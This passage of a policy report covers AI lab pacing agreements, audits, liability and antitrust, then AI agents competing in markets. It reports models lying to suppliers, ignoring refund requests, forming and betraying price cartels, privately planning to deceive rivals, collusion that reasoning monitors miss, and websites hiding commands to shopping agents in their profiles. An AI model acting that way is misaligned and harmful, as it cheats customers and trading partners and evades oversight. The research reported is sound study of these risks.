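The conclusion follows almost directly from the model's setup. Developers choose only their speed, so a policy that affects only safety work can't make them slow down. The accord's supporters didn't promise a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta praised it for giving people more confidence that each company's technology "will work as intended". The model suggests that audits could serve that narrower goal by lowering the risk, if they made companies do more or better safety research. If audits made safety research more productive, developers would race faster, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the gain.

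Audits could also make pacing easier by letting rivals see each other's progress, which matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the companies don't have to publish the results, so rivals see them only if the audited company chooses to share them.

### When the audited company chooses its auditor

An audit is only useful if the auditor is willing to report a failure. When companies choose and pay their own auditors, a strict auditor risks losing clients to a lenient one, so competition pushes auditors to lower their standards too.

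The Indian state of Gujarat has tested a remedy. Its most polluting plants already had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

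Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. The repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had made them up. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

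The experiment shows that the same kind of auditor can give very different reports under different rules, and that honest reports can change what the audited companies do. Because it changed several things at once, it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most.

Credit ratings are a closer parallel to AI audits, because a few expert firms judge products that outsiders struggle to understand. As the first section described, standards fell as Fitch took business from the two larger agencies. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) found a similar pattern in corporate bonds, where the larger agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults as Fitch's market share grew. Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues (2015) argue instead that differences between industries explain both Fitch's growth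 and the higher ratings.

Competition from an agency with different customers seems to have had the opposite effect. Han Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies. Investors want to know about bad risks, so comparison with Egan-Jones's ratings made lenient ones embarrassing. If this is right, adding more AI auditors would help only when some of them worked for the people at risk.

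The accord has no such protection. It establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore pick an evaluator it expects to be lenient and influence which tests count. The independent board committee could reduce the problem by hiring the auditor itself, as the audit committees of listed American companies do for financial audits. But its members would still be directors of the audited company.

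A legal duty to be audited doesn't automatically solve this. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have required annual independent audits for developers of the largest models, but each developer would still have hired its own auditor. A state that wanted to follow Gujarat's example could charge every developer a fee, assign auditors from an approved list, and have a different team repeat some of the tests.

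Better incentives would stop auditors from hiding what they know. But honest auditors could still have the same trouble as Anthropic in telling whether a model has crossed a danger threshold if nobody has invented the tests they need.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to find out which precautions work, so a regulator doesn't need to know.

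But a company can't pay more than it owns, and lawyers call it judgment-proof if the harm it causes could exceed that. Suppose a developer has $10 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance, sparing the public an expected $500 million a year. The developer can lose at most its $10 billion, so the precaution would save it only an expected $50 million a year, and the developer has no financial reason to take it.

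Compulsory insurance could correct this by making the developer pay for the risk in advance, before a catastrophe can bankrupt it. If the developer must insure itself for the full $100 billion, a premium that matches the risk is about $1 billion a year. The $200 million precaution lowers that premium to $500 million, so it now saves the developer more than it costs.

This works only if the insurer notices the precaution. If every developer pays the same premium however careful it is, a developer saves no money by taking the precaution and has even less reason to take it than it would without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance therefore makes people safer only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages.

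*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists ways insurers can reduce risk. They can inspect their customers, charge more for riskier conduct, leave customers to pay part of any loss, and refuse to cover those who ignore safety rules. Some pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But insurers, like auditors, can race to the bottom. Some have underpriced risks to win market share, and some have encouraged customers to comply only superficially or to hide information that could help a plaintiff.

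The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research. He concludes that insurers can do the most to improve safety against catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, where market pressure is weakest. He doesn't expect this to happen without a law, and a badly designed law could disappoint. If it required broad but shallow cover, for example, insurers would spend their effort on routine claims. Trout prefers a narrow duty to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. He would also ban a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still bear its own risk.

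A single insurer can charge an accurate price without losing customers to a cheaper one. It would also have a lot of power over the industry, and if the developers own it, they may be tempted to use that power against new entrants.

In the US nuclear industry, each reactor operator can lose money because of an accident at someone else's plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor site must carry private insurance, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of every other reactor must contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body, whose assessments affect what plants pay to the industry's mutual insurer.

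The same law shows the limits of insurance. Operators owe nothing beyond the $16 billion, and Congress would decide how to handle any damages above that. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima accident at more than $100 billion. Insurers' contribution to the industry's safety is also hard to separate from that of government inspectors, who oversee the same plants and can shut them down.

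AI would be harder to insure than nuclear reactors. Reactors of the same design behave alike for decades, while a new AI model can differ from last year's in ways that matter for safety. Investigators can usually trace radiation to its source, but they may not be able to tell which model helped someone commit a crime. And no insurer could cover the losses from a large enough catastrophe.

Liability would also leave part of the race in place. In Gan's model, making each developer take into account all the hazard it adds lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%, a larger drop than the safety quota produces. But the developers still compete for the prize, and a common rule on speed would lower the chance to 6%.

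### Is an agreement to slow down a cartel?

Developers could in principle write a common rule themselves, but American competition law may forbid it. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their effects, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. For others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could see an agreement to slow down as a restriction on output, and the law firm thinks a safety argument would then be unlikely to save it.

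Holland & Knight cites a case in which the losing defence closely resembled the argument for pacing. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price. It argued that low bids would cause a race to the bottom, with engineers cutting corners and endangering the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because a company can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

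In September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they claim that on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the others endorsed it, the companies agreed to slow down, and that the agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

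The public endorsements may not amount to an agreement, since they didn't set a pace. Under an agreement that did, subscribers would lose something, while people outside the market might gain from a lower risk of catastrophe. By the definitions in the first section, such an agreement could be positive-sum even though it would harm customers, who are the main concern of competition law.

### An exemption or a pretext

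Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. But Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start showing that its models were safe.

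The case for some protection is that legal uncertainty discourages even harmless cooperation. In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines competitors could use to tell which joint projects regulators wouldn't challenge. The Trump administration asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026 but hadn't issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A company's lawyers may well advise against a safety meeting if they can't tell whether it is legal.

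Opponents suspect the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. David Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Outside the administration, Hanley and Rao (2026) also call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

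As AI Central notes, a company that helps to set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. The company has this power whatever it intends. Companies could also set the threshold too low. European carmakers that were working together on technology to reduce emissions agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. This is a real danger for the meetings planned under the White House Accord, because a shared standard that every company can easily meet would make a race to the top less likely.

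Other lawyers think the companies can do a lot without an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited AI companies to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who held the same post under Biden, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the division, argues that existing law protects an agreement to prevent a catastrophe because such an agreement increases output in the end.

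Most of these people could be right at once, because they are often talking about different agreements. Few people object to developers sharing warnings about newly discovered attacks, which doesn't reduce competition. Developers do compete less if they agree on when to release models or how much computing power to use in training. Gan's model suggests that limits on speed would lower the risk far more than safety work alone, so the agreements that might help most are also the hardest to defend in court.

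### Cooperation under supervision

Several proposals would let companies cooperate while a public body watches. The narrowest builds on a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break competition law. A similar statement could cover dangerous model behaviour and ways to prevent it. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan, a procedure known as a business review.

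Neither route gives complete protection. Guidance shows how the agencies intend to act, but it doesn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. The 2014 statement covered technical information, which it distinguished from prices, output and business plans. According to Holland & Knight, the existing law on joint research ventures also offers only partial protection.

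Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes a more ambitious system, in which AI companies would develop safety standards with civil society groups, and a government agency would supervise them and enforce the standards. Similar arrangements already exist in the United States. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body, writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Another industry body sets standards to prevent blackouts, supervised by the federal energy regulator.

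Supervision makes it harder for companies to use safety as a cover for restricting competition, but the supervisor needs enough expertise to recognise when they do. Brookings also cites the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics as a good example of an enforceable standard. That code contained the ban on price competition that the Supreme Court struck down.

The Brookings proposal would keep companies from discussing output, so it wouldn't by itself let them agree on a speed limit. A government could set one instead. In the AI Futures Project's example, outside assessors estimate the risk from each company, and the government caps it. The group guesses that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The assessors would need protection from the pressures that corrupted Gujarat's auditors. The companies wouldn't need an antitrust exemption, because they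 would be obeying a law rather than agreeing among themselves. Even the subscribers suing the companies don't object to their asking for regulation.

The debate was still open in mid-November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. A federal speed limit would probably need Trump's support, but he had already rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

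## How competing AI agents harm the markets they trade in

Competition between AI agents can harm a market in three ways. Agents may deceive customers and suppliers to win business. They may jointly keep prices high, sometimes without communicating. Or they may compete hard on things that do little for buyers, such as being the first to reply. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, where researchers can read every message the agents send but no real customers lose money.

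### Deception that wins business

A shop that tests ten slogans and keeps the one that sells best will end up with an exaggerated slogan if exaggeration sells, even if the shop never meant to mislead anyone. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition for an audience changes language models in the same way.

El and Zou simulated three contests, in which sellers pitched products, candidates sought votes and social media users tried to attract engagement. In each, a language model wrote competing messages and a simulated audience chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. The table gives the results.

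| Contest | Gain in success | Rise in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The harmful content increased even when El and Zou explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

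An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model puts a false claim in 10% of its sales pitches, and a false pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. If the model writes its pitches in pairs and learns only from the winners, 11.8% of the pitches it learns from contain a false claim. If the retrained model lies at that rate and the process repeats, the share reaches about 22% after five rounds in total, although nobody set out to reward lying. If the audience spotted enough false claims that false pitches beat honest ones only 40% of the time, the share would fall.

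The percentages in the table are relative, so 188.6% more disinformation means nearly three times as much, which could still be a small amount if the model produced very little before training. Populist rhetoric also isn't necessarily false. The figures don't show that false claims caused the extra sales, since training could also have made the honest parts of a pitch more persuasive. The simulated buyers couldn't return a product, sue or warn their friends, so the experiment most closely resembles a market in which people buy once and never learn that they were misled.

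An AI agent can also lie to get better terms from a trading partner. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, an AI model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and deals with customers who want refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

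Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This keeps ordinary mistakes out of the count.

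The soda lie saved Opus 5.5 about a quarter of the price, but the most dishonest model doesn't always win. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied and has the highest average balance of any model in the solo test, $15,515. In the competitive version, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, paid customers $655 in refunds and still beat Claude Opus 5, which paid $8.54 over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). If Sol's total covers the same six runs, it refunded about $110 per run, a small amount compared with the several thousand dollars it typically had at the end.

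On the other hand, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had stopped deceiving its trading partners and also made less money than earlier models. Models differ in skill as well as honesty, so none of these comparisons shows what a given model would earn if it stopped lying, which its owner would need to know to decide whether honesty costs anything. The reasoning behind Opus 5's handling of refunds is clearer. In one run, it ignored customers' emails because it saw no clear penalty for doing so.

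### How software learns to keep prices high

Companies that fix prices usually have to communicate with each other, which leaves evidence for a court. Pricing software may be able to fix prices without communicating, and *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration of this.

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every day. If both choose the high price, they earn 8 each, and if both choose the low price, they earn 5 each. If only one chooses the low price, it takes most of the customers and earns 12, while the other earns 2. On any one day this is a prisoner's dilemma, so each seller does better by charging less. But if a seller that undercuts its rival can expect two days of low prices from both before they return to the high price, it gains 4 on the first day and loses 3 on each of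 the next two, so undercutting no longer pays.

A program can discover this by trial and error. Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates. For every combination of recent prices, the table gives the total profit, now and later, expected from each price the program could charge next. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates the table based on what it earns. Because the estimates include later profits, the program can learn that price cuts lead to low profits later.

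The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulated markets learned to charge well above the competitive price without communicating or being told to collude. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and then both gradually raised their prices again. We would expect this pattern from collusion, with a price cut being punished before both sides return to high prices. High prices alone could mean only that the programs had failed to find the more profitable lower price.

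The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market that hardly changed. Few shops could experiment for that long. *Institutional AI* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that how stable the high prices are depends on when the sellers move and what they can observe about each other. It also cites evidence that repricing programs are widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so a substantial part of the competition there is already between programs.

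The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, couldn't observe which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent adjustments. Stations that seemed to have adopted it raised their profit margins by about 9% on average, but only if they had a competitor nearby. In local markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

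The results suggest that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, a station with no competitors should have gained from it too. The results don't show that the software weakened competition in the way Calvano and colleagues describe, since the researchers had to infer which stations used it and couldn't see how it worked.

When two programs separately learn not to undercut each other, their customers pay higher prices. The Sherman Act may not cover this kind of collusion, because the programs may never have made an agreement.

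### Language models and a broken price floor

Language models are trained on text that describes price wars, so they don't have to discover them by trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that pricing agents built on these models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. A company could therefore end up with a colluding agent because of a phrase its lawyers wouldn't think to check.

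Agents can also avoid competing by selling different things. *Institutional AI* describes an earlier experiment in which language models ran firms and decided how much of several products to make. The total output of each product determined its price. The firms could remember earlier rounds but couldn't talk to each other directly. They still learned to divide the market by concentrating on different products.

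When agents can talk to each other, they sometimes form cartels openly. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each is scored separately. In July 2026, Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarising an article by RuntimeWire, the models knew their rivals were AI systems but not which ones, because each used a human name. They could complain to the simulated company's management. Every complaint got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and management never intervened.

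Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. As soon as its rivals agreed, it charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to Inc. Russia, so Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 the next day. Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

The floor didn't hold because matching a small price cut barely punishes it. If customers buy 90 bottles a day and the three sellers share them equally, each earns $19.50 a day at the agreed price. (The 90 bottles are invented, but the prices are from the simulation.) A seller that charges a cent less and gets every customer earns $57.60. When its rivals match the new price the next day, each seller earns $19.20. The seller that cut its price therefore gains $38.10 on the first day and loses only 30 cents a day after that. In the two-seller example,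 undercutting is unprofitable only because the response is much harsher than the original price cut.

Opus 5 was the least reliable partner, breaking 11 agreements over all its arena runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. It once offered to stop a price war while planning in its private reasoning to keep undercutting its rivals on the most profitable products. After breaking a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing for a week, and Kimi K3 kept to the deal while both its rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also went into wholesale without being told to. It offered rivals discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted and threatened a price war if they refused.

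It rejected one price floor as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, but TechRepublic reports that it later moved towards similar arrangements, including proposals to divide the products between sellers.

Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs lists $11,182 as Opus 5's average in the solo test, though other coverage gives that figure as its result against its rivals.

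It is hard to say whether the July cartels hurt customers. A price floor that lasts less than a day does little damage, and customers gain from the price war that follows. Some cartels did hold. In a February arena run, one organised by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism.

### How much a simulated cartel proves

Andon Labs told the models to maximise profit, gave them a manager who never acted, and let them email their competitors. These conditions are close to ideal for misconduct. The July results show that a leading model can plan a cartel, recognise that it may be illegal, and carry on when nothing stops it. They don't measure how often an agent would do this for a real business that told it to obey the law and had someone reading the complaints.

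Inc. Russia reports that the models also knew they were in a simulation. They may behave differently outside it, just as someone who bluffs at poker may be honest at work. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that nobody has established that today's models can. His point makes the results harder to dismiss, but they still don't measure behaviour outside the game. The researchers treat the runs as individual observations and a weak basis for comparing models.

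Standard safety tests have the opposite weakness. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that the model behaved deceptively less often than the company's other recent models. That is consistent with the arena's results, because Anthropic didn't test the model under the arena's combination of a profit target, rivals and weak supervision. For a company that wants an agent to set prices, the arena is probably the more relevant test, even though it is less realistic.

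Anthropic's models have also changed a lot between releases. The June results below are from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, which used other business simulations, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Claude model | Tested in 2026 | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May | Joined cartels, but less than earlier models |
| Fable 5 | June | Formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8 |
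| Opus 5 | July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part |

So a capable agent with a profit target doesn't have to collude. But Opus 5.5 played only four arena games, against two models that didn't collude either, so nobody knows how it would respond to persistent offers from a rival like Opus 5. It made less money than Opus 5 in the solo test, $9,235 compared with $11,182, but its refusal to join cartels can't explain the difference because that test has no rivals to collude with.

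The three models in the September games ended with between about $7,900 and $10,500 each, more than any of the July models. This shows that agents can make good money in the arena without a cartel. It doesn't prove that honest competition pays better than a cartel that keeps collapsing, because the September models were also newer.

### Competing to answer first

Buyers will have agents too, and how those agents choose determines what sellers compete on. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulated market in which customers' agents look for businesses, question their agents, negotiate and buy. The researchers invented the customers and the businesses, so they know what each customer wanted and can measure how much the customer gained from a purchase.

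The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search for businesses worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. A quick reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as better quality.

Two restaurants that compete for orders from such agents win no orders by spending money on better food. If one buys software that replies faster, it gets nearly every order until the other buys the same software. Then neither has an advantage, both have paid for the software, and their customers eat no better than before. This is an arms race, like the universities' contest over football practice centres.

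A person with little time may reasonably accept the first good offer, because comparing offers is tedious. An agent has much less reason to, since it can read dozens of offers in seconds. Saving people the effort of comparing offers is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

The models date from 2025, and later ones may choose better. Until they do, sellers have a reason to study and exploit the bias. *Institutional AI* cites Affonso (2026), who found that a platform and the businesses that sell on it can separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of shopping agents. This harms customers, again without any agreement between the platform and the sellers.

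### Where the remedies conflict

Each of these failures breaks at least one of the four conditions. False claims win when the people who choose the winner can't see quality, which breaks the first condition. An agent that takes the first offer also breaks the first, because it doesn't use the information it has, and the third, because it gives the whole prize to whoever is first. A cartel's customers are worse off even though they can see the price. The cartel breaks the second condition, because the sellers don't bear the cost of high prices, and the fourth, because no enforced rule stops them.

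Better information for buyers would therefore make lying less profitable, but it could also help a cartel. In the example with two sellers, a price cut gains 4 on the first day and costs 6 over the two days of low prices that follow. If the rival takes two days to notice the cut, the undercutter gains 8 before it loses 6, so undercutting is profitable again. A website that displays every price the moment it changes helps customers find the cheapest seller, but also helps sellers catch one another undercutting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing between AI developers often depends on their being able to see one another's actions in the same way.

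Breaking up a cartel can make other problems worse. When a bottle that costs the seller $1.50 sells for $2.15, the profit on about three more bottles covers a refund. If competition pushes the price down to $1.55, covering a refund takes the profit on 31. Customers can see the price before they buy, but they learn how a seller treats complaints only when something goes wrong, so a seller under pressure will be tempted to save money on refunds. Opus 5.5 refused to give customers refunds even though it never joined a cartel.

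Sellers could solve this by all agreeing to honour refunds, which would also help customers. But an agent that rejects every agreement with its rivals would reject that one too, and an agent that will discuss refunds with them may go on to discuss prices.

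## Market rules that reward AI agents for real quality

The owner of a market can't see what the agents trading there know or intend, but it can choose rules under which honest agents earn more than dishonest ones. Choosing rules this way is called mechanism design, and auctions are the simplest example.

### An auction in which honesty pays

Suppose a cloud company auctions an hour of computing time, and three AI agents, A, B and C, bid on behalf of their users. The hour is worth $100 to A's user, $80 to B's and $50 to C's. Each agent submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If each agent bids what the hour is worth to its user, A wins and pays $80, so A's user gains $20.

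No agent can do better by lying. A's bid affects whether A wins, but not what it pays. If A bids anything above $80, it still wins and pays $80. If it bids less than $80, it loses the auction and misses the $20 gain. B could win by bidding more than $100, but it would then pay $100 for an hour worth $80 to its user. In general, a bidder wants to win when the highest rival bid is below the item's value to its user, and to lose when it is above. Bidding exactly that value achieves both, whatever the rivals bid.

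If the winner paid its own bid instead, A would want to bid just above B, so it would have to guess B's bid. If it guessed too low, B would get the hour even though A's user values it more. The second-price rule goes back to a 1961 paper by William Vickrey. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes a wider family of mechanisms, named partly after Vickrey, in which reporting truthfully is also each participant's best strategy.

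The argument for honesty assumes that the bidders act separately. Suppose A and B form a ring and agree that B won't bid. A still bids $100 but now pays only C's $50. A and B can share the $30 saved, which the seller loses. If C joins the ring too, A gets the hour for nothing.

B gains nothing by cheating on this agreement, because it would still have to outbid A's $100. If winners paid their own bids, A would have to bid low, say $51, to benefit from the ring, and B could cheat by bidding $52 and gain $28. The price floor in Vending-Bench Arena similarly collapsed because one seller could win customers by charging a cent less. The second-price rule therefore makes it easy for separate bidders to be honest, but it also makes a ring harder to break.

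A minimum price limits the damage from collusion. With a minimum of $70, A and B would save only $10. But the seller would sell nothing on days when no bidder values the hour at $70 or more. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents built on language models colluded in auctions.

### Forbidding collusion and penalising it

A platform can tell agents not to collude or penalize them when they do. *Institutional AI* compares these approaches in a simulated market like the one described earlier, where firms run by language models learned to divide the products among themselves.

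The experiment has three versions. In the first, nobody governs the market. In the second, the firms' instructions ban collusion. In the third, the platform publishes machine-readable rules and enforces them while the market runs. It also keeps a log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, with digital fingerprints that would reveal tampering. The researchers measured how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the production of each product became, and used these measures to grade the level of collusion. Enforcement reduced collusion compared with both the ungoverned market and the written ban.

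Banning collusion doesn't by itself make it less profitable. In the earlier example with two sellers, each earns 8 a day at high prices and 5 at low ones, so collusion earns each an extra 3 a day. If the platform detects one colluding day in ten, the fine has to be more than 30 to make collusion unprofitable. A fine is unnecessary for a model that refuses to collude anyway, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in its few arena games, but an open platform can't count on all its sellers using such a model.

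Collusion between AI agents is hard to detect. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* cites a finding by Lee and Park (2026) that monitors who read the agents' written reasoning miss collusion. A platform that relies on prices instead has to distinguish a cartel from sellers whose prices are similar because they face the same costs.

Penalties may also come too late. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) used three models to test pairs of agents that had earned rewards for colluding. When the researchers announced that the rewards had stopped, agents built on two of the models colluded about as much as before. Those built on the third, GPT-6-Luna, colluded less in 8 of 15 runs, which is too inconsistent to count as a clear effect. The agents' private reasoning shows that they read the notice and accepted collusive deals anyway. Penalizing collusion while the rewards continued didn't reliably stop it either,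 but wiping both agents' memories stopped it in every run.

In *Sticky Collusion*, the agents were already used to colluding when the penalties began, which may help explain why penalties worked less well there than enforcement did in *Institutional AI*. This is a reason to enforce rules from a market's first day. Fear of retaliation may also sustain collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier evidence that pricing agents avoid cutting prices partly because they expect rivals to punish them. Wiping an agent's memory of its rivals would give it less reason to expect punishment, but a platform can wipe only the memories it controls, and the agent would also forget which suppliers had been honest.

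Cartels also get weaker as more sellers join. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that three language-model agents that weighed future profits raised prices by 36%, while four raised them by 11% and five by 3%. When language models competed against the simpler Q-learning programs, they couldn't sustain a cartel because the programs couldn't interpret the models' attempts to signal cooperation through prices. A platform can therefore make collusion harder by admitting more sellers that run different kinds of software, without having to prove that anyone colluded.

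### Websites that describe themselves

More sellers and lower prices don't help a buyer who can't tell which seller is good. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a simulation called WildRegistry. A user's agent receives a search request and chooses which websites to ask for documents. Before choosing, it can read only a short profile that each website's own agent wrote. The chosen websites return documents, and the final answer cites some of them.

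Guo and colleagues took 9,771 real requests from six months of traffic on a search service for AI research agents and replayed them in order, one day at a time. The market has 100 websites, including Wikipedia and the Guardian, which together hold over 18 million documents. Ninety of the websites never change their profiles, while the other ten can rewrite theirs after each day to gain exposure, which means being cited more often and more prominently in the final answers.

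These ten sites can't see their rivals' profiles or how the user's agent chooses. Each has a record only of which requests reached it, what it returned and whether the answer cited it. A site can use this record to add claims to its profile, whether or not its past deliveries support them. Academia.edu, for example, added a line suggesting itself for queries about "research, sustainability".

The main experiment covers 60 days and 4,675 requests. Exposure for the ten sites rose by 48.6%, while the quality of the agent's choices fell by 1.25 points from 51.91, on a scale where 100 means picking the best five websites in the best order. The fall is small but statistically clear, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.83 points.

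Each answer has a fixed amount of exposure, so whatever the ten sites gained, other sites lost. Suppose a site's new profile moves 0.2 of an answer's exposure from another site's document with a relevance of 3 to one of its own with a relevance of 1. The two sites' gain and loss cancel out, but the average relevance of the answer falls by 0.4. Rewriting was therefore negative-sum for all the websites and users taken together.

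The bad state is stable because a site loses nothing by making a false claim. If a site claims to cover sustainability but the answers never cite its documents on the subject, the claim still brings it new requests, so it stays in the profile. In the first third of the experiment, a site changed the terms in its profile on 38.9% of days, compared with 2.5% in the last 20 days.

Guo and colleagues call this an approximate rewriting equilibrium. It is weaker than an equilibrium in this report's sense, because profiles stop changing under one method of rewriting but a site might still gain by switching to another. Four other ways of writing profiles brought no material gain in exposure. But sites that hid commands to the user's agent in their profiles got 2.38 times as much exposure as they did from ordinary rewriting, and the quality of the choices fell another 6 points. A check at registration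 caught these profiles and removed the advantage.

### Credit for past delivery

The remedy, Delivery-Evidence Credit, uses the platform's record of which websites have actually contributed to answers. It has two parts.

The first, Credit, works before the user's agent chooses:

1. The platform looks for earlier requests with the same need, or one close enough for the old answer to be useful.
2. It checks whether an answer to one of those requests cited a document from the website, and whether the document's title fits what the new request asks.
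3. If so, it adds a note to the website's profile giving the earlier request and the document's title. The note contains no score or recommendation.

For a request about why Cubans were protesting, the platform noted that an earlier answer had used a New York Times article on hunger and the Cuban protests. The agent ranked the newspaper first instead of fourth and used three of its documents in the answer.

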